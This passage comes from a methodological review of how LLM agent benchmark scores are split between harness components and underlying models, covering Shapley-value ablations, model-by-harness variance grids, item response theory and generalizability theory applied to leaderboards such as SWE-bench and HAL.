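| Shopping | 26.3% | 32.4% | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 |
| Travel routes | 58.7% | 71.9% | 0.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | −0.6 |
| Ordering tickets | 19.9% | 62.9% | 0.3 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Theorem proving | 5.5% | 85.3% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| Operating system | 1.0% | 60.8% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |
| Robot cooperation | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |

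Which module benefits most from a better model depends on the task. In theorem proving, the action module, which writes the formal proof steps, accounts for most of the gain. In the operating-system tasks, the agent has to learn most of what it needs from the terminal's output, and reasoning matters most.

CapaBench compares two models in each module but never removes a module, so its values don't measure how an agent would perform without one. The low values for reflection show only that using Claude instead of Llama in that role added little. That would happen if reflection were useless, but also if both models did it well or if the agent rarely used it.

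Yang and colleagues also used the Shapley values to build mixed agents, choosing the model with the highest value for each module. The mixed agents beat the best single model on four of the seven groups of tasks, by 1.5 to 5.8 points, and tied it on two. On mathematics, the mixed agent scored 83.8%, compared with 86.6% for Qwen2.5-32B running all four modules.

### All 32 combinations of five parts

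In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu switched parts of the harness on and off and ran all 32 combinations on 100 questions from each of two tests, HotpotQA and GSM8K. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Answers are scored by F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well their words match the correct answer. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, with at most four steps per question.

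| Part | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Planning had a negative value on both tests. On GSM8K, the agent with all five parts solved 24% of the problems, while an agent with only tools, structured reasoning and reflection solved 43%. On HotpotQA, the best agent had only tools. It averaged 0.233 over ten runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.177 for the agent with all five parts.

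Some of the large value for tools comes from being able to submit an answer at all. The tools component includes the command for submitting, and an agent without it had no regular way to answer. The five GSM8K values add up to 0.24, the full agent's score, so the bare agent scored about zero.

The smaller values are based on little data. Ming Liu calculated them from a single run of each agent on 100 questions, and later repeated 16 of the HotpotQA agents ten times. Adding planning to tools lowered the score by 0.080 in the single run, but by an average of 0.011 over the ten repetitions, which is well within the range of chance. The drop from adding memory to tools shrank from 0.104 to 0.006. Repeating all 32 agents could easily change the order of the four smaller values, and perhaps some of their signs.

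Ming Liu also concludes that developers can't find the best combination by adding parts one at a time, but on the paper's published GSM8K numbers, that method would have found it. Liu argues that adding any one part to tools makes the agent worse, so the search would stop at tools alone, which score 22%. However, the paper's table puts tools with reflection at 33%, and adding structured reasoning to those two gives the best combination.

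It is also uncertain how strongly the parts interact. A regression that gives each part a fixed effect and ignores interactions explains 92% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores. Much of that comes from the gap between agents with tools (0.204 on average) and agents without them (0.043). Adding an interaction for every pair of parts made predictions worse on combinations left out of the fit, and the data are too noisy to establish most of the interactions.

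### Five choices on four scientific tasks

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, had far more data. They varied five choices together:

- information: nothing beyond the task, the name of a suitable specialist model, instructions for loading and calling it, or a full recipe for the task
- reasoning: none, reasoning that the harness discards after each step, or reasoning that it keeps
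- verification: four prompts, from no mention of checking to an order not to submit without convincing evidence
- budget: 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- model: Qwen3.5 in three sizes

This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. The researchers ran each one five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640 attempts. In three of the tasks, the agent had to operate a published scientific model to do something its own language model does badly. These tasks were using images to estimate how far away galaxies are (through their redshift), recognizing a type of DNA sequence called a promoter, and predicting how RNA molecules fold. The fourth task was an astronomy quiz, on which the specialist model was weaker than the agent's own language model.

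The table shows the difference in average score between the best and worst setting of each choice. The unit is the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same configuration.

| Choice | Promoters | Redshift | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Budget | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Verification prompt | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

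Information had the largest effect on every task. Agents with more of it also cost less to run and predicted their own scores more accurately. However, such a ranking depends on the range of settings tested. The highest level of information was a complete recipe, and on the redshift task every finished run that had it matched the specialist model's published method. With any less information, most finished runs did no better than guessing the average. A study that left out the recipe, or compared models that differed more than three sizes of Qwen3.5, might have ranked the factors differently. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, budget had the largest effect, ahead of information.

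Some choices reversed the effect of others. More time raised the large model's average score but lowered the average scores of the two smaller models. On the redshift task, agents with no extra information did worse with 20 minutes than with 5, while agents that knew how to call the specialist model did better. The researchers suggest that an agent without enough knowledge or ability spends the extra time on an approach that doesn't work and then submits the result. Only finished runs have a score, so a longer limit also changes which runs count. However, the redshift pattern remained when the researchers compared only configurations that had finished runs at all three limits.

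Repeated runs often disagreed. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some of the five runs and ran out of time in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt at one of the three specialist tasks, differences between configurations explained only 46% of the variance in scores, and the rest came from repeating the same configuration. If r is that share, the average of k runs has a reliability of

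k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.46, it takes about five runs to reach the usual reliability standard of 0.8. Including finished runs that were not genuine attempts raises the number to about six, and to eight on the redshift task. These numbers apply to ranking configurations that differ widely. Telling two similar agents apart can take more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, calculated that detecting a 2-point difference takes nine.

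The verification prompts barely changed what agents did. Without any request to check, 19% of runs compared their work with reference data, and with the strictest prompt, 22% did. About three quarters of runs checked only that the answer had the right format. In another version of the experiment, with Qwen3.5 and Step-3.7-Flash, agents could call a tool that scored their current answer. The share of runs that checked against a reference then roughly tripled, regardless of the prompt.

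Scores also rose on every task, but the tool calculated them from the correct solution, which agents in real use would not have. The answer key gave the same advantage in the self-correction experiments. A realistic tool, such as one that tests the answer on a separate set of examples, would probably help less. Part of the tripling is also automatic, because using the tool counts as checking against a reference.

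The astronomy quiz shows that access to a tool can lower a language model's score. The models answered about 97% of the questions correctly on their own. When they ran as agents with access to the weaker specialist model, they used it in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%.

### Steps within a skill

Each added part doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination of ten parts takes 1,024 agents. Running each agent once on 500 tasks would use about 364 billion tokens, based on Shi and colleagues' average per task.

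Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SkillShapley* when they measured the parts of a single component. They divided the written instructions in each of three skills into 9 to 11 steps. To calculate exact Shapley values, they ran each skill with every possible subset of its steps, which meant 512 to 2,048 versions per skill.

Removing one step at a time from the full skill had produced many ties, but the Shapley values separated the steps. One of the most valuable steps was a rule, in a skill for repairing factory schedules, for when to consider moving a job to another machine. A sentence explaining why Word sometimes splits up placeholder text had a slightly negative value. Liu and colleagues conclude that the useful steps link a condition to a decision and that background facts add little.

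To keep the cost down, the researchers tested each version on only three examples, so its score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. They checked the ranking by showing that success rates fell fastest among versions without the top-ranked steps. But those rates come from the same runs that produced the ranking, so this is a weak test.

Liu and colleagues also propose a shortcut. They first test the full skill, the empty skill, each step alone, and the full skill with each step removed in turn. They then choose versions that differ by one step from many versions already tested, because each such pair gives another measurement of what a step adds. This needs at most 243 to 363 versions. They describe the result as a biased approximation that is good enough for ranking steps.

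Other methods need fewer runs. *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates the value of each of an agent's tools from a random sample of tool combinations. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) needs no reruns. It divides credit among cooperating agents by tracing which outputs in a single trajectory depended on which others. However, a single trajectory can't show whether the other agents would have found another way if one had been missing.

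### From credit to design

A Shapley value depends on the baseline system. Yang and colleagues tested this on the robot tasks by replacing Llama 3 8B with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default model. For the reasoning module, 92% of pairs of tested models stayed in the same order, but for reflection only 58% did, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

How much a part contributes also depends on the model. In single runs on HotpotQA, adding reflection to tools lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B version's by the same amount. The stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same with tools alone (0.396) as with all five parts (0.398).

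Even for one model and one starting point, the Shapley value is an average over agents, some of which nobody may want to build. The translator in the Lean study has a positive value because it helped when the agent had no compiler feedback. Anyone building that agent would include feedback, and with feedback on, the translator lowered accuracy by 2 points on average. The two checks that catch the same mistakes would get 5 points each, and those values don't show that a developer could delete either check without hurting performance.

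For decisions about an existing agent, a plain ablation is often more useful than a Shapley value. In the invented example, planning has a Shapley value of −1, but removing it from an agent that has both parts raises the score by 4 points.

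## Separating the model's contribution from the harness's

Ablations and Shapley values divide credit among the parts of one harness. To compare the effect of the whole harness with that of the model, researchers run several models in each of several harnesses and put the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each harness. The first section's example, in which models A and B scored 62 and 58 in different harnesses, fills only two of the four cells in such a grid.

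### Dividing the spread in a grid

Let B(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h. Every score in the grid is a sum of four numbers:

B(m, h) = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is the model's average across all harnesses minus the overall average, and the harness effect is the same thing for a column. The interaction is whatever is left. In a complete grid the variances add up exactly:

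Var(B) = Var(model effects) + Var(harness effects) + Var(interactions)

Dividing each term by the total gives the variance shares.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness keeps every past step in the context, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness compresses the context, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retries failed calls. The full harness also checks the agent's work after each step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

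| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

GLM-5.1 has a model effect of about 0.1 points and the full harness has an effect of about 5.1, so without an interaction the pair would score 63.2. It scored 65.5, so the interaction is 2.3 points. Across all nine cells, the variance is 0.56 for the model effects, 16.67 for the harness effects and 1.81 for the interactions, in squared percentage points. The harness therefore accounts for 88% of the total variance and the model for 3%. Some of the remaining 9% is chance rather than interaction, because each cell has only two runs.

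Zhang and colleagues summarize the grid differently. They take the variance across harnesses for each model, which averages 18.48, and the variance across models for each harness, which averages 2.37, giving a ratio of 7.8. Both averages include the interaction (1.81), which lowers the ratio. The main effects alone, 16.67 for harnesses and 0.56 for models, would give a ratio of about 30.

All three models used fewer tokens in the full harness than in the minimal one, and GPT-5.4 used about half as many, so greater token use does not explain the full harness's better results.

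### The harness as the controller of a feedback loop

Zhang and colleagues use the grid to support the Binding Constraint Thesis, which holds that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the harness often matters at least as much as the model. They explain this using control theory. At step t, the attempt is in some state s_t, which includes the context and any stored memory. The harness chooses which part of that state, c(s_t), to show the model. The model keeps nothing between steps and returns an action drawn from a probability distribution that depends only on c(s_t). The harness then uses the action and its result to build the next state.

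On this view, the harness is responsible for recovering from mistakes, and three properties of the loop are especially important. Stability is whether the attempt tends to get closer to its goal. Context drift is how fast relevant information leaves the context, and control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting an error and a correction reaching the model. Logs from the grid partly illustrate these properties. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix and then ran out of steps or lost track of what they had learned. In the full harness, the added checks caught failed edits and broken tests before the agent submitted its patch.

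The loop explains how a small change in software can have a large effect, but that effect need not be larger than the effect of changing the model, because the loop's behavior also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues grant that a better model makes fewer errors, but hold that the response to errors does not improve with the model. This seems too strong, because when a harness passes a failed test back to the model, the model still has to work out the repair. They also didn't measure the three properties in their grid, so the scores show that these harnesses mattered but not why.

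The harness was likely to account for a large share of the spread because the researchers chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and built the harnesses to differ. They acknowledge this, limit their thesis to comparable models and do not claim that the 7.8 figure applies generally. They also admit that "comparable" is hard to define, since the leaderboard they used to judge it also mixes models and harnesses. Even without the weak minimal harness, the choice of harness accounts for 71% of the spread and the choice of model for 4%, so that harness is not the main reason for the result.

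Their evidence that harnesses change the ranking of models is weaker. When they compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, the order reversed in six of nine cases. Three of those reversals depend on a half-point gap between two models that tied in the first of the two runs. If two models had different results on just 12 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 3.5 points. The only larger gap in the grid is GLM-5.1's 5-point lead over Kimi K2.6 in the full harness. The effect of the harness is much clearer, because every model improved at each step and gained 8.5 to 13 points overall.

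The two runs of each cell differed by at most one point, less than expected on 100 tasks given Bjarnason and colleagues' reruns.

### The opposite result on 54 benchmarks

Shi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the 16 combinations of model and harness in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from the small GPT-5 nano up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model ran in Terminus-2, a harness that belongs to none of the three companies, and in its own developer's harness: Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI. On the scores from 54 benchmarks they fitted

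score = baseline + model effect + harness effect + benchmark effect + error

where the benchmark effect allows for some benchmarks being harder than others. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model effects spanned 45.1 points and the harness effects 8.7, a ratio of 5.2. The same measure can be worked out for Zhang and colleagues' grid. There the harness averages span 10.0 points and the model averages 1.8, a ratio of about 5.5 the other way.

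The smaller harness effect in the Harbor data was still systematic. Shi and colleagues looked for the main patterns in the 16 by 54 table of scores. The largest, general ability, accounted for 67% of the variation. The second accounted for 10% and cleanly separated the eight Terminus-2 configurations from the other eight.

This time the design favored the model. A set that includes both GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Pro will show large differences between models whichever harness is used. The scores of the three flagship models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) span only 10.6 points, 1.2 times the range across harnesses. Many of the 54 benchmarks also consist of exam-style questions, such as GPQA-Diamond, where an agent doesn't need to recover from errors over dozens of steps. Zhang and colleagues exclude both short tasks and models of very unequal ability from their thesis, so the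 Harbor result doesn't refute it.

The harness effects in this study also apply to fewer models than they appear to. Codex ran only GPT models, so its 8.7-point advantage over Terminus-2 is the average gain of three GPT models. Claude Code's advantage is 4.2 points for Claude models, and Gemini CLI's is 0.5 points for Gemini models. Because the equation has no interaction term and no Claude model ran in Codex, the data can't show whether Codex is a better harness in general or only for GPT models.

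How well a harness works may depend on the model it is paired with. In a smaller test on 82 hard tasks, Claude Code solved four more tasks than Terminus-2 when both used Claude Opus 4.8. With six models from other developers, Claude Code's results ranged from two fewer tasks than Terminus-2 to one more. These differences are too small to settle the question.

### How the choice of systems sets the shares

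The Harbor estimates can be used to see how far the answer depends on which models are in the set. Suppose the estimated effects added up in the same way for every pairing, and each model ran in all four harnesses. The variance shares would then be:

| Models in the set | Model | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 94% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 61% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 | 3% | 97% |

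All three rows use the same harnesses, with the same effects. The models in the last row happen to have almost equal effects, so nearly all of the remaining spread comes from the harness, much as in Zhang and colleagues' grid.

This calculation assumes that there are no interactions. A complete grid doesn't need that assumption, and Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, published one with ten models and seven harnesses. It covers 274 office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data and reporting on it, and programs award partial credit for each finished piece of work. From the 70 average scores, the shares come out as follows:

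| Models in the set | Model | Harness | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Qwen3.8-27B scored between 58 and 65 in five harnesses but only 34 in Nanobot and 26 in Goose. Those two low scores produce much of the remainder in the first row. Gemma-4-31B is weaker than the others in every harness, so leaving it out as well removes most of the difference between models. The remaining eight models average between 65.8 and 70.7 points, and for them the model and the harness matter about equally. The remainder in their row is a large share of a small total. Each agent attempted each task only once, so ordinary variation between runs could account for more than half of that remainder.

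No harness was best for all ten models. Yao and colleagues checked whether matching harnesses to models would help by choosing a harness for each model on some tasks and testing the choice on others. Compared with using one good harness for every model, which already avoided the worst pairings, matching changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

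The choice of harnesses can skew the result, just as the choice of models can. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested agents on scientific problems in eight fields, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions, in more than 25,000 runs. They attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the model and 1.5% to the harness. But they compared only two harnesses, both basic loops, while the models ranged from a 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 41.4% is also the share explained by an estimate of each model's reasoning ability in each field, based on separate sets of questions, so it is not quite the share explained by the model itself.

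Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better harnesses alone cannot stop these agents from ignoring evidence. Testing two simple harnesses can't establish that, but a second experiment gives it more support. The researchers put the opening steps of successful attempts into the agent's context, which is more help than an ordinary harness provides. In the fields that required forming and testing hypotheses, scores improved only when the agent received nearly the whole solution.

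### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Complete grids are expensive, and public leaderboards are full of gaps. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze exams, can work with incomplete tables because it estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted it to agents by giving the model and the harness separate abilities:

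P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model + θ_harness − β_task))

Here β is the difficulty of the task. When the two abilities add up to β, the agent has a 50% chance of success. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits, and one more logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

The scale can be used to estimate how much a better harness helps. Ge and colleagues estimate an ability of 2.61 for Claude Opus 4.5, −0.49 for the Terminus-2 harness and 0.77 for the ForgeCode harness. Switching from Terminus-2 to ForgeCode thus adds 1.26 logits. The table applies the equation to a task of average difficulty from each of three benchmarks. In the hardest, GSO, agents must make software run faster.

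| Benchmark | Difficulty | Opus 4.5 in Terminus-2 | Opus 4.5 in ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −0.87 | 95% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.41 | 85% | 95% |
| GSO | 2.91 | 31% | 62% |

The same improvement adds about 3 points on an easy task and 30 on a hard one. These figures are predictions, because the study's Pro and GSO results each came from a single harness. Still, they show why a harness's percentage-point gain on one benchmark may be a poor guide to its gain on another, even with the same harness and model.

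Ge and colleagues tested the equation by hiding the results of some agents whose model and harness both appeared elsewhere in the data, then predicting which tasks those agents had solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the equation gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93.0% of the time. The figure was 85.2% for predictions based only on each task's average success rate, and 94.9% for an ordinary item response model fitted to data that included the hidden results.

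Ge and colleagues conclude that the model's ability and the harness's ability simply add, with no interaction between particular models and harnesses. Their accurate predictions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. When they replaced the sum of the two abilities with whichever was larger, the measure of accuracy fell only from 0.939 to 0.937. These are very different theories of how agents work, so a test that barely separates them can't show that abilities add. The estimates of harness ability are also shaky, since 46 of the 72 harnesses occurred only once in the data. Ge and colleagues warn that abilities may stop adding as more developers train models alongside specialized harnesses.

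### Why most leaderboards cannot separate the two

If model A has run only in harness a, and no other model has run there, we can estimate only the sum θ_A + θ_a from its results. A total of 2.0 could be a strong model in a mediocre harness (1.5 + 0.5) or the reverse (0.5 + 1.5). Both predict the same result on every task, so more tasks or more attempts would not distinguish them. Separating the two contributions requires running A in a harness that other models have used, or running another model in harness a.

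Most models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard have been run in only one harness, and most harnesses have run only one model. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed 166 runs from the leaderboard and found this to be true of 93 of the 111 models and 39 of the 65 harnesses.

Bulut's equation adds a third term to the agent's ability for the particular pair:

ability = model effect + harness effect + pair effect

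The method treats each kind of effect as a random draw from a normal distribution and estimates the variance of each. It always produces a split, even for runs where the data can't determine one. If a run is the only evidence about both its model and its harness, the method divides the run's ability in proportion to the estimated variances. Using the variances for the whole leaderboard, it credits such an agent, if one logit above average, with about 0.53 logits from its model, 0.38 from its harness and 0.09 from the pairing of the two. The split would be the same even if the agent's entire advantage came from the harness.

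Bulut therefore kept removing runs whose model had only one harness or whose harness had only one model until no such runs remained, then repeated the analysis on the rest. For SWE-bench Verified, this crossed subset has 10 models and 10 harnesses.

| Data | Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one disclosed model per run | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
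| SWE-bench Verified, crossed part | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed part | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

Part of the increase in the model's share from 53% to 81% comes from a change in the set of models, so the increase is not purely a correction toward the true share. The variance of the model effects rises from 1.66 on the whole leaderboard to 5.11 in the crossed part, while the harness variance falls only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the crossed part would have given 59% for the model, 30% for the harness and 11% for the pair. With 35 runs, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% intervals run from 54% to 93% for the model and from 2% to 39% for the harness.

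Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives firmer estimates because more than half of its models ran in at least two harnesses and most runs included five attempts at every task. The intervals are 82% to 93% for the model's contribution and 4% to 14% for the harness's.

Many models on this leaderboard ran in the same harness, Terminus-2, which also allows an independent check on the estimated model effects. Bulut estimated these effects without the Terminus-2 runs, then compared them with the models' actual results in that harness. The correlation was 0.95 across 25 models. Ge and colleagues had found 0.97 in a similar comparison, but their estimates included the Terminus-2 runs.

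Knowing the harness was of limited use for prediction. When a model and a harness had both appeared in other runs but never together, the pass rates Bulut's method predicted on SWE-bench Verified were off by 7.4 points on average. Averaging the model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the test also included some pairs that had already run together, the error was 4.1 points for Bulut's method and 4.9 for averaging.

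Zhang and colleagues proposed this kind of analysis as an outside check on their thesis, which would be in doubt if harnesses consistently varied less in ability than models. Harnesses did vary less on both leaderboards, but the leaderboards mix strong and weak models, a case the thesis excludes. A proper test needs similar models in harnesses that people actually use. The eight similar models in Harness-Bench come closest to this. Their result, 31% for the model and 28% for the harness, is consistent with the milder claim that the two are comparable, but does not suggest that the harness is several times as important.

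### Whether a good harness is good for every model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, audited much the same SWE-bench results and put more weight on the harness. Among models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 15.6 points. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in nine harnesses, was 29.8 points. Among harnesses with at least two models, the median gap between models was 12.0 points. In a fit to 20 model-harness combinations with overlapping models and harnesses, the harness effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects spanned 47.9.

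Those two ranges are closer together than Bulut's shares of 14% and 81%. Computing a variance involves squaring, which makes the larger factor look more dominant, while a range depends only on the two most extreme entries. The fit explains 98.9% of the variance, but that figure makes it look better than it is, because the fit uses 16 independent numbers (to estimate an overall level, 10 harnesses and 7 models) to explain only 20 scores.

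Liu and colleagues also tested nine sets of two models and two harnesses for interactions, meaning that the harness's effect depends on the model, and found statistically significant ones in six. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an agent from the software company EPAM did slightly better than a harness called Agentless, but with GPT-4o it did much worse, so no single adjustment for the EPAM harness would be right for both models.

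Ge and colleagues saw no need for interactions, but Bulut's results suggest that this disagreement is mostly about the size of the effect. Removing the pair effect made Bulut's equation fit significantly worse on both leaderboards. In the crossed part of SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation of the pair effect is about 0.56 logits, enough to raise a 50% chance of solving a task to 64%. The pair effect accounts for only 5% of the variance in this very unequal set of models, but 0.56 logits would be a large difference between two current models that score within a few points of each other.

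Some of the pair effect reflects things other than compatibility between the model and the harness. EPAM submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and it solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. The model and harness names stayed the same, but the software had presumably changed. Only 46% of the Verified submissions in the audit named a single model in a usable form. In two result files, all or most tasks were wrongly marked as unsolved, and Bulut found that including these runs would have raised the pair variance more than fivefold.

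Changing the harness rarely reverses the order of two models whose scores are far apart. In the crossed part of SWE-bench Verified, Bulut was able to make 15 comparisons of two models in the same two harnesses. The order reversed in two of them, both with small gaps between the models' scores. Zhang and colleagues found reversals in six of nine comparisons, among models they had chosen because their performance was close.

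The top entries on the Verified leaderboard have very similar scores. When Liu and colleagues retrieved it in July 2026, the two leading entries had each solved 396 tasks. The top ten had all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so their results differed on only 164. Neighboring entries in the top thirty were typically one task apart in score, and none of the 29 differences between neighbors was statistically significant. On the original benchmark of 2,294 tasks, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test found significant differences between 14 of 23 neighboring pairs.

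The model's large share across the whole leaderboard comes mostly from the difference between strong and weak models. That share doesn't help someone choose between two of those top entries, because both use strong models. Moving either model to another harness could change its score by more than the current gap between the two entries.

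## How far a ranking carries to other tasks and harnesses

The variance shares in the previous section describe models and harnesses already tested. But people usually want to apply a ranking elsewhere, for example to choose a model for their own code in a harness the leaderboard never included. Rerunning the benchmark can't show whether the ranking would hold there, because every rerun uses the same tasks and harness.

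### An approach from educational testing

Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and N. Rajaratnam introduced generalizability theory in 1963 for test scores that depend on more than the person taking the test. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, give the example of a clinical exam in which a student sees an actor playing a patient while an examiner watches. The mark depends on the student, the examiner, the actor and the medical case.

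The researcher first decides what to rank, here the students, and then lists the conditions under which the ranking should hold. These conditions, known as facets, are the examiners, actors and cases. The list should include any condition that the researcher would accept in place of the one used, which *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* calls "acceptable substitutes". A student's average over all of them is the universe score. One student's lead over another is lasting if it appears with every examiner, but if it appears with only one, it may disappear with the next.

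A generalizability study (G study) estimates how large these two kinds of difference are. A decision study (D study) then uses the estimates to calculate how many examiners and cases a future exam needs.

A good fit between model and harness is part of what a ranking of complete agent systems should measure, but it is a source of error in a ranking of models, since it may not carry over to another harness. The conditions a ranking covers matter as much as what it ranks. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, points out that agreement between reruns supports conclusions only about the one prompt and model tested.

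### The reliability of a model ranking

Suppose every model attempts t tasks in each of h harnesses. The generalizability coefficient for ranking the models is

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MH/h + V_E/(t·h))

- V_M is the variance of the models' universe scores, which are their averages over all acceptable tasks and harnesses.
- V_MT is the model-by-task variance. It is large if models have different strengths, as when a generally weak model is good at database bugs.
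- V_MH is the model-by-harness variance. It is large if different models suit different harnesses.
- V_E is the residual, which covers luck in individual attempts and the effects of particular combinations of model, task and harness.

The coefficient ranges from 0 to 1. Averaging over more tasks reduces the terms that contain t but leaves V_MH/h unchanged. The formula has no term for harness quality, because a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change their order. This holds only if all the models run in the same harnesses.

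Take V_M = 1, V_MT = 2, V_MH = 0.5 and V_E = 3.29, measured in squared logits. (The last number is π²/3, the variance that a logistic model assigns to the chance part of a single success or failure.) With 50 tasks and 2 harnesses,

reliability = 1 / (1 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.033) ≈ 0.76

With unlimited tasks, the only error left comes from the harnesses, and reliability reaches 1/1.25 = 0.80. With 50 tasks and 5 harnesses, it is about 0.87. Adding three harnesses therefore makes this ranking more reliable than adding any number of tasks would.

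Five harnesses also require more attempts. The next table keeps the total at 100 attempts per model.

| Tasks | Harnesses | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.78 |

Testing on twenty tasks in five harnesses is slightly more reliable than testing on unlimited tasks in two. With only ten tasks, the choice of tasks matters more and reliability falls.

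Reliability is also the squared correlation between the measured scores and the universe scores. If both follow a normal distribution, the chance that a test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π

This gives 84% for a reliability of 0.76, 75% for 0.5, and 50%, the same as tossing a coin, for 0.

When ranking complete systems, differences between harnesses and the fit between model and harness count as signal rather than error. Suppose the variance between harnesses is 0.5 and the harness-by-task variance is 2. The signal is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, the error on 50 tasks is (2 + 2 + 3.29)/50 ≈ 0.15, and reliability is 0.93. A ranking of models based on 50 tasks in one harness would have a reliability of only 0.62.

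### Systems and models on HAL

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had already applied the theory to more than 4,000 language models run without harnesses. They found that a model's submitter explained about 9% of the variance that affects rankings, more than its architecture. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, extended the approach to agents. Their main data are 29,923 attempts from HAL, covering nine benchmarks, 13 harnesses and 54 models (each reasoning setting counts as a separate model).

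| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| tau-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
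| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Online-Mind2Web, where agents do tasks on live websites, would rank two randomly chosen models correctly only about 63% of the time. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise model reliability by less than 0.10 on every benchmark.

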